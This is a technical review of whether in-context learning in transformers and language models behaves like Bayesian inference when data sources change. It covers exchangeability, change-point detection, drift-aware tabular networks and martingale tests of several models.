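Nobody can list the sources of the text that language models train on, so Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) analysed artificial text in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their process draws a hidden "concept" for each document. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which generates the whole document. One concept might be the short biography, which tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far.

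The model uses the same ability when its prompt is made of examples. In their illustration, the prompt gives Einstein's nationality as German and Gandhi's as Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". Each example raises the posterior probability of the concept that links names to nationalities, which moves the forecast towards "Polish". After n examples, the likelihood of a rival concept θ relative to the right one is exp(n r(θ)), where r(θ) is the average log likelihood ratio per example. If r(θ) converges to a negative value, the rival's posterior weight shrinks exponentially with n.

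But such prompts make strange documents, since biographies rarely go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each join between examples can supply misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top answer still becomes the best one as examples accumulate, provided that the evidence each example gives about the concept outweighs the misleading evidence from the joins. If the concepts are too similar for that, the expected error still falls as the examples get longer. They also trained small networks on synthetic documents with hidden concepts. The networks learned in context, and this depended on the hidden concepts.

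The proof assumes that all the examples in a prompt share one concept, and so come from a fixed source. Suppose there are two possible tasks and each example favours its own task by a factor of nine, as a flip does for two coins that land heads 90% and 10% of the time. If a prompt has ten examples of the first task and then switches to the second, a predictor that makes this assumption needs ten examples of the second task to reach even odds. The hidden Markov predictor with a 2% chance of switching reached 95% probability after three.

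The framework could allow for change if the hidden states within a concept represented topics, because moving between topics would then be part of the concept. Whether a model expects its task to change would depend on whether its training documents changed topic. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* also cautions that the proof does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts.

### Generating the future as a way of inferring a parameter

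Ye and Namkoong's account requires only that the model's forecasts respect exchangeability, so it doesn't need hidden Markov models. It applies exchangeability to units such as documents or question-and-answer pairs, since nobody expects the words within them to be exchangeable. A model that meets this requirement can infer a parameter by generating future data.

In the search tool example, a model that makes the uniform-prior forecast gives the next call a 23% chance of failure. The model draws an imaginary outcome with that probability, adds it to the record, updates the forecast, and repeats this for thousands of calls until the share of failures settles. Other runs settle at other values, with an average of 23% and a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The distribution of these values is the posterior distribution of the tool's failure rate, although the model has no variable for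 that rate. The rate is a function of the whole infinite record, so uncertainty about it is uncertainty about data that have not arrived yet, an idea Ye and Namkoong trace to de Finetti.

A single forecast doesn't show how successive outcomes are related. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a fair coin with one that always lands the same way, though nobody knows which. The forecast for the first flip is 50% heads for both coins, but generated runs are about half heads for the first coin and all heads or all tails for the second. In a bandit task, agents that used generated runs had up to 60% less regret than agents that used only next-step forecasts.

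Inferring a parameter from generated data in this way depends on exchangeability. A forecaster with a discount factor of 0.88 gives each new outcome a weight of about 12%, however long the run has been, so every run it generates eventually becomes all failures or all successes instead of settling at a rate in between. If we inferred the tool's true failure rate from these runs, we would conclude that it is either 0 or 1, which the record of twenty calls already rules out.

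Ye and Namkoong also prove that an exchangeable model recovers from a poor prior over rates. If the test data come from a fixed source, the model's average loss approaches that of the best source it allows for, and the gap shrinks roughly as (log T)/T, where T is the sequence length. A poor prior over change is harder to recover from, because after each change the predictor again has only a few relevant observations.

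### What ordinary text implies

Text is not exchangeable, and Genewein and colleagues cite unmarked topic switches within documents as a reason to study sources that change. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, measured how dependence in text fades with distance, using Wikipedia samples in six languages. The mutual information between two bytes, which is the number of bits one supplies about the other, fell from about 2 bits for neighbouring bytes to between 0.1 and 0.5 bits for bytes 512 places apart.

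Mutual information in the text falls with distance but remains above zero at longer distances, so the items are neither independent nor exchangeable. Independent draws would have no mutual information at any distance. An exchangeable sequence would have the same amount at every distance, because every pair of items has the same joint distribution. A model trained on this text should learn that nearby items usually matter more, and that distant ones still matter somewhat. However, much of the early drop must come from spelling and character encoding, so these figures don't give a hazard rate for topics.

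They also don't show that the rules behind the text change. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich reproduced the same slow decay with small random programs whose rules, like those of the server with good and bad spells, stay fixed for a whole sequence. Some of a program's hidden variables update at every step, and others only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often. When all the variables updated at every step, total long-range mutual information fell by 18%. After a million bytes of context, a network trained only on the output of such programs predicted Wikipedia text with a loss of 0.9 to 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language, compared with 8 bits for a uniform guess.

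Lists of numbers and outcomes in text are also seldom random draws. People write down prices that rose, rankings from best to worst, or a run of results that they found remarkable. Even a small share of patterned lists can affect the best forecast. Suppose one in a hundred lists of heads and tails in the training text simply alternates, and the rest come from fixed coins with every bias equally likely. After eight alternating flips, there is a 76% probability that the list is a plain alternation and an 88% probability that the next flip will continue the pattern. After four heads and four tails in any other order, heads and tails are equally likely on the next flip. A text-trained model that reacts to order in a list of coin flips may therefore be predicting correctly for the lists it trained on, even if the flips in the prompt are independent. Stating in the prompt that the flips are independent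 should help only to the extent that such statements in the training text preceded truly random flips.

### Priors that designers write by hand

Some developers avoid this uncertainty by generating all the training data themselves. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-fitted networks, for which the prior is a program that samples prediction tasks. In each training step, the program samples a task and generates a dataset from it, and the network's predictions of some withheld labels are scored by log loss. Müller and colleagues prove that this loss equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact Bayesian forecast, plus a constant. For Gaussian processes, a standard family of priors over curves, they could calculate the exact forecasts, and the network's forecasts were nearly identical.

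Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, applied the method to small tables, such as medical records with one patient per row. The rows of each synthetic table all come from one randomly drawn model, often a causal one in which some columns influence others. Each row gets fresh noise, and the network treats the rows as an unordered set. This prior suits the headache trial, but not hospital records from ten years in which treatments changed. If a table has a date column, the network can use it like any other feature, but its training did not specifically prepare it for dates later than any in the record.

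*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) changes the prior so that each row has a time index, and a second random causal model uses that index to shift some of the influences in the first. The rows can still form a set, because the time index gives the information their order otherwise would.

Helli and colleagues tested the network on later periods than those it had data for. Its accuracy was 75.4% on eight synthetic datasets, against 66.5% for the strongest alternative, and 73.6% on ten real ones, against 71.2%. The gain on real data is modest, and the area under the ROC curve was almost the same (0.822 against 0.820). In one synthetic example, the boundary between two classes moved steadily over time. The new network continued the movement into future periods, while the original TabPFN largely kept the old boundary.

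Allowing for drift appeared to slightly lower accuracy on held-out rows from the same periods as the training rows. On the real datasets, this accuracy was 81.4%, against 82.2% for the original network, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The developers trained both versions on about 31 million synthetic datasets each, and a further test indicated that most of the improvement came from the new prior, with at most a slight contribution from the new encoding of time. This is good evidence that the training distribution, more than the type of network, determines what a model assumes about change.

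### What the architecture adds

A network can learn a prior from its training data only if it can represent that prior. A transformer builds its representation of each item by attention, a weighted average over other items in which the weights depend on the items' content. On its own, this average does not depend on the items' order, so designers usually add position codes, which record where each item stands. Language models also have a causal mask, which lets each item draw only on earlier ones.

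A network that ignores the order of its inputs can't represent a prior that includes change unless each input contains its time. If a developer trained one on the fourteen-flip sequences in which 1% of coins change, it would make the same forecast for every arrangement of ten heads and three tails. Only about 1.3% of these arrangements come from a changed coin, so its best forecast of another tail is 27%. When all three tails come last, the right forecast is 52%, but more training would not bring the network to it.

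Conversely, a network that can use order may respond to it even when order is irrelevant. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on flips of fixed coins, either without position codes or with one of four common kinds. Without codes, reordering the flips had no effect on the forecast, as the design guaranteed. With any of the four, reordering changed the forecast slightly. Over 200 flips, the average excess loss relative to the KT estimate was about 0.002 bits per flip, and the worst orderings they sampled raised it to between 0.005 and 0.010. These networks had learned to be almost exchangeable, and their remaining sensitivity to order came from their design, since the order of the flips carried no information.

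Chlon and colleagues conclude that the position codes are responsible. But a causal mask can also reveal order, because the first item has no earlier items to draw on, while the tenth has nine. A second layer of attention can use that difference. Their network without position codes avoided this by pooling all the items.

Ignoring the order of past items is also not enough to make a model exchangeable. Mittal and colleagues give a counterexample with three binary items. The first two are independent, and each is 1 with probability 2/3. The third is 0 with a probability equal to the average of the first two. Swapping the first two doesn't affect the forecast for the third, but the sequence 1, 1, 0 has probability 4/9 and the sequence 1, 0, 1 has probability 1/9. Exchangeability requires the forecasts at different steps to be consistent with one another, and masking alone does not ensure this.

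In tests on data from Gaussian processes, Mittal and colleagues found that a standard causal mask did about as well as an order-blind one up to the training length, and about 10% better beyond it. Ye and Namkoong had reported large gains from a design meant to enforce exchangeability. Their 0.2-million-parameter network did much better on long sequences than a 9-million-parameter network in the style of GPT-2, an early language model. But the larger network had position codes, and removing them improved its performance. The two findings are compatible if position codes hurt performance at unfamiliar lengths more than the causal mask does.

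### When "implicitly Bayesian" is a testable claim

Any model with consistent forecasts assigns a probability to every possible sequence. If we call that distribution its prior, the model is Bayesian by definition. Even the predictor that counts only the last five calls is Bayesian in this sense, because it would be optimal for a source whose outcomes depended on the last five in that way. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) concludes that language models broadly follow Bayesian updating on biased coins, and attributes the deviations mainly to miscalibrated priors. That may well be right, but explaining a model's behaviour by its prior is informative only if the prior also predicts behaviour that wasn't used to estimate it.

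The cleanest solution is to fix the prior before training, calculate the exact Bayesian forecasts and compare the network with them, as *Universal priors* (2026) and several experiments on small networks do. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its training mixture is unknown. A researcher can instead estimate the prior from some responses and use it to predict others. Suppose a model has read ten heads and then one tail, and forecasts another tail with probability 18%. A predictor with uniform priors on the biases would give the same forecast if it assigned a probability of 1/100 to a change after the tenth flip. That predictor must then forecast 52% after a third consecutive tail and 85% after a sixth. A forecaster with a fixed discount factor of 0.85 also starts at 18% but reaches only 67% after the sixth, so the later responses can distinguish the two explanations.

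Comparing a model's forecasts with two standards is informative only where the standards differ. Chlon and colleagues compared a language model's forecasts for random data with four possible outcomes to the Bayesian forecast and to the raw frequencies. After four observations, the model's forecasts were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequencies. After 256, the difference was only 0.001 bits, because the two standards had nearly converged. Adding one to each count, a common non-Bayesian correction, matched the model about as well as their Bayesian standard did, but it is also the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior.

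Falck and colleagues instead test the martingale property, which requires every future item to have the same predicted distribution as the next one. All exchangeable priors imply this property, so none of them can explain the predictions of a model that fails the test. But a prior that allows for change may lack the property, though exponential discounting has it despite giving old data less weight. A failure may therefore mean that the model's updating is incoherent, or only that its prior allows the source to change.

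## Small networks trained on sequences that change

Researchers who generate the training sequences themselves can compare a network's forecasts with the ideal forecasts to check whether it has learned the right assumption about change.

### Coins that change without warning

Genewein and colleagues ran this test on binary sequences of 256 items. Each sequence consists of segments, and each segment is a run of flips of a single coin. The change points between segments are not marked, so a network has to work out from the flips alone when the coin changed and what the new coin's bias is.

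The change points followed one of four patterns. In the first, changes came at fixed intervals, for example every 20 flips. In the second, every segment length from 1 to 256 was equally likely. The other two patterns came from the priors of the exact algorithms, Partition Tree Weighting and LIN, each of which is optimal for its own pattern.

Some of the networks were transformers, which can look back at every earlier flip. Others were recurrent networks, which read one flip at a time and keep an internal state of fixed size. One recurrent design, the LSTM, has gates that control what stays in that state. Genewein and colleagues trained each design ten times from different random starting weights and tested every trained network on 10,000 new sequences. They measured total regret against an oracle that is given both the change points and the biases.

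The networks came very close to the exact algorithms. On the LIN data, every copy of every design matched LIN almost exactly. On the Partition Tree Weighting data, the best copy of each design was near the optimum, though the plain recurrent network had a slightly larger error and some copies trained less well than others. When changes came at fixed intervals, the networks fairly reliably learned the schedule and did as well as a predictor that is given the time of each change. Even that predictor has some regret, because it must learn each new bias. With a change every 20 flips, the bound on the KT estimate limits this regret to about 41 bits over the whole sequence.

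Genewein and colleagues had no exact algorithm to compare with for segments of uniformly random length, although Adams and MacKay's run-length method would provide one if the hazard rate after r flips were set to 1/(257 − r). Networks trained on sequences with these segments had lower regret than LIN, so they had evidently learned something about the segment lengths that LIN's general-purpose prior leaves out.

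*Memory-based meta-learning* is the usual name for this kind of training, in which every sequence comes from a new source and the network has to identify that source from memory. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) lists other cases where such training has produced near-ideal predictors, including variable-order Markov processes and the outputs of short random programs.

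### When the changes follow another pattern

A network that has learned one pattern of changes should do worse on another. Genewein and colleagues tested this on sequences with uniformly random segment lengths, using the networks they had trained on the two algorithms' priors. The LIN-trained networks had almost the same regret as LIN itself. The networks trained on the Partition Tree Weighting prior did slightly better than the exact algorithm, and those that had matched it most closely in the first test did worst on the new pattern. This makes sense because the prior strongly favours changes at a few positions, above all the midpoint, so a network that has learned it only roughly does less badly when changes fall elsewhere.

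The researchers also tested networks trained on 256 flips on sequences of up to 4,096. Every design fell further behind Partition Tree Weighting as the sequences grew, though the two LSTM designs held up best. In a sample sequence, the transformer's predictions began to worsen right after flip 256, where its training sequences had ended.

Part of this decline comes from the networks' wrong prior about where changes occur rather than a breakdown in their calculation. The exact algorithm's prior depends on sequence length, and for 512 flips the most likely change point is after flip 256, where the networks had never seen a change. When a change did occur there, they gave it a lower probability than the algorithm did. When none occurred, all of them except the transformer predicted better than the algorithm at that point. In one sequence of 512 flips with no change, an LSTM's predictions were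 worst relative to the algorithm's around flips 128 and 384. Flip 128 is the most likely change point in its training data, but flip 384 is beyond any position it had seen. The network seems to have learned a rule about multiples of 128 and applied it to later positions.

### Networks that have never met a change

If a network's training data determines whether it assumes a source is stationary, a network trained only on fixed sources should adapt slowly when one changes. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested this with transformers trained on sequences from a 64-symbol alphabet. Each symbol stood for a pair of values, and each value followed its own eight-state Markov chain. Each training sequence had new transition probabilities, which stayed fixed throughout. In the test, one or both chains switched to new transition probabilities after 256 symbols.

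The ideal predictor for the training data keeps adding to the same counts after the source changes. The transformer's regret closely followed that predictor's before the change, through the jump when it happened, and during the slow decline afterwards. By symbol 1,024, three quarters of the sequence had come from the new source, but changing both chains still added 0.350 bits per symbol to the transformer's loss.

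Because the chains are independent, Feder and Urbanke had predicted an extra loss of 0.345 bits, twice the extra loss from changing a single chain. Any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the match between the two regret curves is better evidence than the doubling that the transformer had learned to assume a fixed source.

### How a transformer can weigh possible change points

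*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a network could carry out the calculation, which none of these results explains. It constructs a transformer that does so for a regression problem. Each prompt contains pairs of an input x, a list of numbers, and an output y, a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights change once, at some point in the prompt, and the transformer has to predict the output for the latest input.

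For example, suppose x is a single number, so that y is roughly a slope times x. If the first five pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4), (1, 2), (1, −1) and (2, −2), the slope is 2 for the first three and −1 for the last two.

The first layer computes running sums of x², xy and y². Attention produces averages, so the layer multiplies each running average by the number of pairs so far, which it gets from the position codes. After three pairs the sums are 6, 12 and 24, and after five they are 11, 7 and 29.

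The second layer isolates segments by subtraction. If the change came after the third pair, the sums for the new segment are 11 − 6 = 5, 7 − 12 = −5 and 29 − 24 = 5. The best slope for a segment is its sum of xy divided by its sum of x², which here is −1. The sum of y² is needed to measure the fit, because the squared error that remains is

Σy² − (Σxy)²/Σx².

The same subtraction works for every other candidate.

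| Change after pair | Slope of the later pairs | Squared error over both segments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 7.7 |
| no change | 0.64 | 24.5 |

The remaining layers turn these errors into posterior weights and average the candidates' predictions. If the noise is small, the candidate with a change after the third pair gets nearly all the weight, and the transformer predicts with a slope close to −1. With more noise, several candidates keep some weight, and the transformer's prediction falls between theirs.

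In their published derivation, Dudley and colleagues compute each weight from the pairs after the candidate change, incorrectly stating that the terms for earlier pairs cancel. Those terms differ between candidates because each candidate places a different set of pairs before the change. In the example, the later pairs fit a slope of −1 perfectly whether the change came after the third pair or the fourth. We need the earlier pairs to tell that the fourth doesn't belong with the first three. The missing terms are easy to restore, since the running sums at each candidate already describe the earlier segment.

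### Why not knowing the date takes more attention heads

A transformer layer usually has several attention heads, each computing its own weighted average over earlier positions. To read the running sums at a candidate change point, a head has to put nearly all its weight on that position, so each candidate requires its own head. If the change could have come after any pair from 10 to 20, the construction uses eleven heads for the candidates and one for the latest total. If the change point is known, one head is enough, and the layers that compare candidates are unnecessary. If nothing is known about the change point, the number of heads grows with the length of the prompt.

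The number of attention heads in the proof is sufficient, but a trained network may need fewer. The recurrent networks of Genewein and colleagues have none, yet they came close to the ideal forecasts for coins whose bias changed several times. The proof also covers only a single change and linear relationships, and it doesn't establish that training would find the required weights.

Dudley and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2-style transformers on prompts of 30 pairs, with the change equally likely to come after any pair from 10 to 20. They used four versions of the position codes. One gave no information about when the change would come, another gave the range of possible points, a third gave the exact point from the start, and a fourth gave the exact point only once the change had happened. They tested the models on 5,000 prompts in which the change always came after pair 12.

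The network given the range closely followed the Bayesian average over candidate dates. The network given the exact date at the start closely followed a regression fitted only to the current segment. Withholding the range made little difference, because the network had learned from its training data that changes come between pairs 10 and 20.

The results were similar when each prompt was a series of 40 states in which each state depended on the one before. The change came after one of steps 15 to 25 in training and after step 17 in the test.

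### The loss before the change

Networks that didn't know in advance when the sequence would change made larger errors even before the change. Dudley and colleagues attribute this to hedging, and a short calculation shows why an ideal predictor would hedge too.

When the predictor forecasts pair 11, the chance that the weights have already changed is 1/11. The new weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best forecast after a change is zero. To minimise the expected squared error, the predictor should therefore multiply the forecast from the old weights by 10/11. If pair 11 then fits the old weights, a change between pairs 10 and 11 becomes unlikely, which leaves ten possible dates and makes the factor for pair 12 about 9/10. If the weights still haven't changed by pair 19, the factor for pair 20 is 1/2.

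These reductions are right on average over the training prompts. In the test they could only hurt performance, because the change never came before pair 12. A network given the time of the change could use the old weights in full until then.

At pair 13, the first with new weights, every network's error jumped. The network given the date in advance had no data on the new weights, so it predicted from its prior. The others still relied mostly on the old weights and made much larger errors. The network given the date only after the change caught up one step later, while those never given it needed several more pairs.

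Old data can still be useful after a change. In another version of the task, the new weights were the old ones with their signs reversed, plus a little noise. If an old weight was 2, the best first guess for the new one was −2. The network with access to the date of the change closely matched an ideal predictor using this relationship, even though the construction assumes that old and new weights are unrelated.

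### Knowing the date of a real change

People often know in advance when real data will change, such as when a new health policy starts. Dudley and colleagues tested whether knowing the date helps TabPFN, a network for small tables that was trained on synthetic data. They didn't retrain the network, but added a column to its input that gave each row's distance from the change.

Their first test used records of infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021, cut into episodes of 30 time steps around policy changes. The network received the other episodes in full and the target episode up to the present, and forecast the next three values. With the extra column, its mean absolute error was about 25% lower for the forecasts most affected by the change, which started shortly before it and ran across it. The advantage faded as data from the new period accumulated.

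Every version of the table, including the one without dates, also had a column for whether the policy was expected to raise or lower cases. Adding the date gave the network both the timing and the direction of the shift. A forecaster who knows only the date of a change may gain less.

The second test used daily values of the S&P 500 share index and the federal funds rate, the main US short-term interest rate. The added column gave the number of business days to or from the nearest statement by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. For both series, average error was lowest with this column, higher when the distance was encoded in sine waves, and highest without dates. The network predicted the next day's value of each series, so the test doesn't show whether it could predict how widely prices would swing, although the abstract describes the task as volatility forecasting.

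Both tests concern the value of being told about a change. They provide little evidence on whether the network can detect one by itself.

### Steady drift and a fixed rate of forgetting

Many sources drift instead of breaking. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, study a regression problem in which the weights move a little at every step:

wᵢ = a wᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 and eᵢ is random noise. This is a first-order autoregression. The closer a is to 1, the longer the old weights remain a guide to the present ones.

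They analyse a simplified network layer called gated linear attention. Ordinary linear attention adds up information from all past items with equal weight. The gated version multiplies its running total by a factor g before adding each new item, which is the discounting rule again. For inputs whose components are independent and equally variable, the trained layer's prediction after n examples is

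ŷ = c × Σ gⁿ⁺¹⁻ⁱ yᵢ ⟨xᵢ, xₙ₊₁⟩,

where ⟨xᵢ, xₙ₊₁⟩ measures how similar an old input is to the new one, and c is a constant that the layer learns. Each past output counts for more if its input resembles the new input, and for less if it is old. Setting g to 1 turns this into ordinary linear attention.

When the weights drift, the best g is below 1. Qin and colleagues find that it equals a in two simplified cases. This is because the correlation between the present weights and those j steps ago is about aʲ. If there are many weights to learn, each past example adds roughly the same amount of noise, so it is best to count each example according to how closely its weights match the present ones. When a is 0.95, this gives an effective memory of 20 examples. Outside these cases, the best g also depends on the noise, the length of the prompt and the spread of the inputs.

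The abstract calls this a "learnable recency bias", but in the analysis and the regression experiments, the researchers chose g and trained only the other weights. They compared several values of g and found that the rate of forgetting with the lowest loss depended on the drift in the data. The experiments don't show a network finding that rate during training. The original version of gated linear attention could in principle do so, because it computes a separate factor for each item from the data.

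Qin and colleagues also report lower errors for their layer than for two classical tracking methods, least mean squares and recursive least squares. These are weak baselines here, because each kept the same setting at every rate of drift, while g could vary. When a was 0.8, the classical methods had squared errors of 0.264 and 0.256, and always predicting zero would give an expected error of about 0.28. When a was 0.95, their errors were 1.01 and 0.89, against 1.03 for always predicting zero. The ideal predictor for this problem is a Kalman filter that tracks all ten weights, but Qin and colleagues don't compare their layer with one. By a rough calculation, its error would be about 0.5 when a is 0.95.

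Adding layers reduced the error further. Qin and colleagues suggest that different layers track changes at different speeds, though they have no theory for this yet.

Qin and colleagues also replaced the attention in GPT-2 with linear attention, with and without a gate, and fine-tuned both versions to classify text from examples in the prompt. With the gating factor g at 0.9, the gated version more accurately judged whether a film review was positive and whether one sentence follows from another. They take this as a sign that it adapts to non-stationary data, but the labelling rule stays the same throughout these prompts. If the factor applies to every token (a word or part of a word), a single layer has an effective memory of only about ten tokens. The gain may instead come from better use of neighbouring words.

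### Tasks that change during training

The data can also change during training, even if nothing changes within any single prompt. *Temporal Task Diversity* (Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with regression prompts of 16 pairs. A task is a set of eight weights that stays fixed throughout a prompt. At any time in training, the prompts come from a pool of M tasks.

A network can learn either of two solutions. The specialised solution memorises the M tasks and identifies which one the prompt contains. The general solution uses ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks its estimates towards zero, to estimate the weights from the prompt, so it also works for tasks outside the pool. Raventós and colleagues had earlier found that, with a fixed pool, networks learn the specialised solution when M is small and the general one when M is large.

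Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues changed the pool of tasks over 524,000 training steps. In one version, every task changed by a small random amount at each training step. In the other, new tasks replaced old ones at random times. Both kinds of change led networks to adopt the general solution at smaller values of M, and faster change had a larger effect.

They followed networks with a pool of 32 tasks in more detail. To find out what a network assumed before reading any data, they had it generate 5,000 prompts with no input and estimated the weights behind each one. This is the same idea as generating future calls to infer the search tool's failure rate. The middle column of the table, derived from the random walk's formula, gives the time it takes for a task's correlation with its earlier value to fall to 37%.

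| Step size of the random walk | Training steps until a task is largely different | What the network assumed about tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | the 32 tasks in the pool |
| 0.0001 | about 20,000 | the 32 tasks currently in the pool |
| 0.001 | about 2,000 | between the current pool and the long-run average |
| 0.01 | about 200 | between the current pool and the long-run average |
| 0.1 | about 20 | the long-run average over all possible tasks |

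At a step size of 0.0001, the network kept up with the pool for most of training, continually replacing what it had memorised. These results come from a single training run per step size. In the larger set of experiments, with seven runs per setting, networks never settled on either solution in some settings with very few tasks and fast change.

The table rules out a simple account in which training is Bayesian updating on all the data seen so far. Such updating ignores the order in which data arrive, and over a long run the changing pool covers the same range of tasks as an unlimited one, so the network should always have ended with the general solution. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues reject a second explanation, that the total number of tasks seen determines the solution, because many networks stayed specialised after seeing more tasks than it takes to produce the general solution in a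 fixed pool.

Two explanations remain. The network may respond to the number of tasks it has seen recently, or training may favour solutions that don't need constant relearning. The experiments can't distinguish between them, because faster change increases the number of recent tasks and makes memorised solutions less stable. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues suggest cycling through a fixed set of tasks, which would make memorised solutions unstable without adding new tasks.

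Neither solution counts old pairs in a prompt less than new ones. Both assume, correctly, that the weights stay fixed until the prompt ends. A network can therefore train on data that constantly changes and still treat every prompt as stationary. To learn to forget within a prompt, it needs training prompts in which forgetting helps.

### From small networks to language models

The experiments show that standard networks can learn the right assumption about change if their training sequences contain the right kind of change. We can't infer from them which assumption a language model makes, because its training mixture is unknown. Feder and Urbanke caution that, even for small networks, matching an ideal predictor's loss does not prove that the network computes a posterior.

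Two of the studies nevertheless lead to opposite expectations. Feder and Urbanke predict that language models will adapt to a shift as slowly as a predictor that assumes a fixed source. This would follow if each training document, like their sequences, came from a single source throughout. They expect the account to fail when training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources.

Genewein and colleagues were instead thinking of documents that switch topics without marking the change. A model trained on such text should adapt quickly, but they suggest that this could also make it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text inserted into its input redirects its behaviour. Language models also go through several training stages with different data. If they resemble the networks that kept up with a changing pool of tasks, the most recent stage could affect their assumption about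 whether the world is stationary more than its share of the data would suggest.

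## Language models on data whose order carries no information

Flips of a single coin are a good first test of what a language model assumes about change, because we know the coin's probability of heads stays the same. Old flips are therefore as informative as recent ones, and the same prediction is right for the next flip and for one fifty flips from now.

### The martingale test

Falck and colleagues base their test on the headache trial. Fifty patients receive the new drug and fifty receive ibuprofen, and after the first 50 results the company wants to decide whether to stop early. It could have a language model generate the 50 missing results one at a time, check which drug did better, and repeat this many times.

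Before the model generates anything, its forecasts for patient 51 and patient 100 should be the same, since the order of the patients carries no information. Once it has generated patients 51 to 99, its forecast for patient 100 will differ from run to run, but the average over many runs should still equal the original forecast. If it doesn't, the model has changed its view of the drug merely by reading its own output, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination". The requirement is the martingale property. For every k,

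P(item n + k is z | first n items) = P(item n + 1 is z | first n items).

Falck and colleagues check two of its consequences. The first statistic, T₁, is the average of the first half of a generated continuation minus the average of the second half. The second, T₂, is the average of

zᵢ × (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ),

where zᵢ is the i-th generated item. For coin flips, T₂ is positive if a 1 makes another 1 more likely on the next flip than k flips later. Both should be zero apart from chance variation.

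The data were coin flips with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of a 1, draws from a Gaussian with variance 1, and short patient records in which fever made a disease more likely. In the coin and Gaussian tests, each model read 20, 50 or 100 observations and generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the data. The researchers reshuffled the observations for each continuation. For comparison, they simulated continuations from an exact Bayesian predictor that assumes a fixed source, and took the range that contained 95% of its results.

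After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within this range on continuations of 25 flips. The main exception was GPT-4, on the coins with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. The models left the range more often on continuations of 100 flips. Llama 2 and Mistral also generated 1,000 flips after reading 100, and these sequences drifted steadily towards 1.

The models did worse on the other data. Given 100 observations from a Gaussian with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on continuations of 50 numbers, though the models often passed when the mean was 0. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

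Another statistic measures how much the estimated bias of a fair coin varies between continuations. For a Bayesian model, this spread should shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of flips read. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall. They were also the only models in the study with instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests. Falck and colleagues suspect this training made the problem worse. Fine-tuning a small GPT-3 on coin sequences improved its results, but it still didn't pass every check. All these models are now several generations old.

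### Whether a model that fails is "not Bayesian"

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. But a Bayesian who allows for change fails the same test. Suppose a predictor thinks that a new coin replaces the old one with probability 0.02 at each flip, and that new coins are fair on average. If it gives the next flip a 75% chance of being a 1, its forecast for the flip k places ahead is

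0.5 + 0.25 × 0.98ᵏ⁻¹.

The forecast probability for a flip fifty steps ahead is about 0.59. The forecast moves towards 0.5 because the current coin will probably have been replaced by then. The predictor is perfectly coherent.

Over a continuation of 100 flips, this predictor's T₁ would be about 0.10. By a rough calculation, the reference range for 200 such continuations is ±0.013, so the predictor would fail the long test. A predictor with a 2% hazard rate would also fail the short test, where its T₁ would be about 0.05 and the range about ±0.025. At least when the coin is biased, a predictor with a 0.5% hazard rate would pass the short test and fail the long one, as most of the models did on the coins. After 50 flips of the 0.7 coin, its T₁ would be about 0.01 on short continuations and about 0.04 on long ones.

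Two of the results don't fit this more charitable reading. First, the continuations of 1,000 flips drifted towards 1 for both the 0.3 coin and the 0.7 coin. A predictor that assumes new coins are fair on average would drift up after the 0.3 coin and down after the 0.7 coin. To drift towards 1 after both, it would have to assume that new coins land on 1 almost every time. Second, the numbers GPT-3.5 generated in the Gaussian test had a variance of 0.71, although the prompt gave the variance as 1. Uncertainty about the mean, or an assumption that it changes, can only raise the variance above 1, so GPT-3.5 got the noise wrong whatever it assumed about change.

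The prompts also stated that order was irrelevant. The coin prompt described the data as "independent, identically distributed tosses of a coin" with an unknown probability. A model that still allowed for a change of coin did not give that statement full weight. The design of the drug trial rules out a change in the drug's effect between patient 51 and patient 100, so a belief that the effect will change harms the drug company as much when it is coherent as when it is incoherent.

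The failures therefore show that these models did not predict like a Bayesian who accepted the prompt's description, but a Bayesian with other assumptions might still predict as they did. Falck and colleagues concede in an appendix that the hidden-Markov account of Xie and colleagues is a Bayesian model without exchangeability. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) describes a still broader class of Bayesian mixtures, whose sources can depend on the history in any way and which includes exchangeable mixtures as a special case.

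Passing the checks on T₁ and T₂ is also weaker evidence than it seems. A forecaster with a discount factor of 0.88 has the martingale property, so it would pass both even though it gives almost no weight to flips more than a few dozen back. Only the spread of its continuations would reveal this, because that spread never shrinks towards zero as the number of flips grows.

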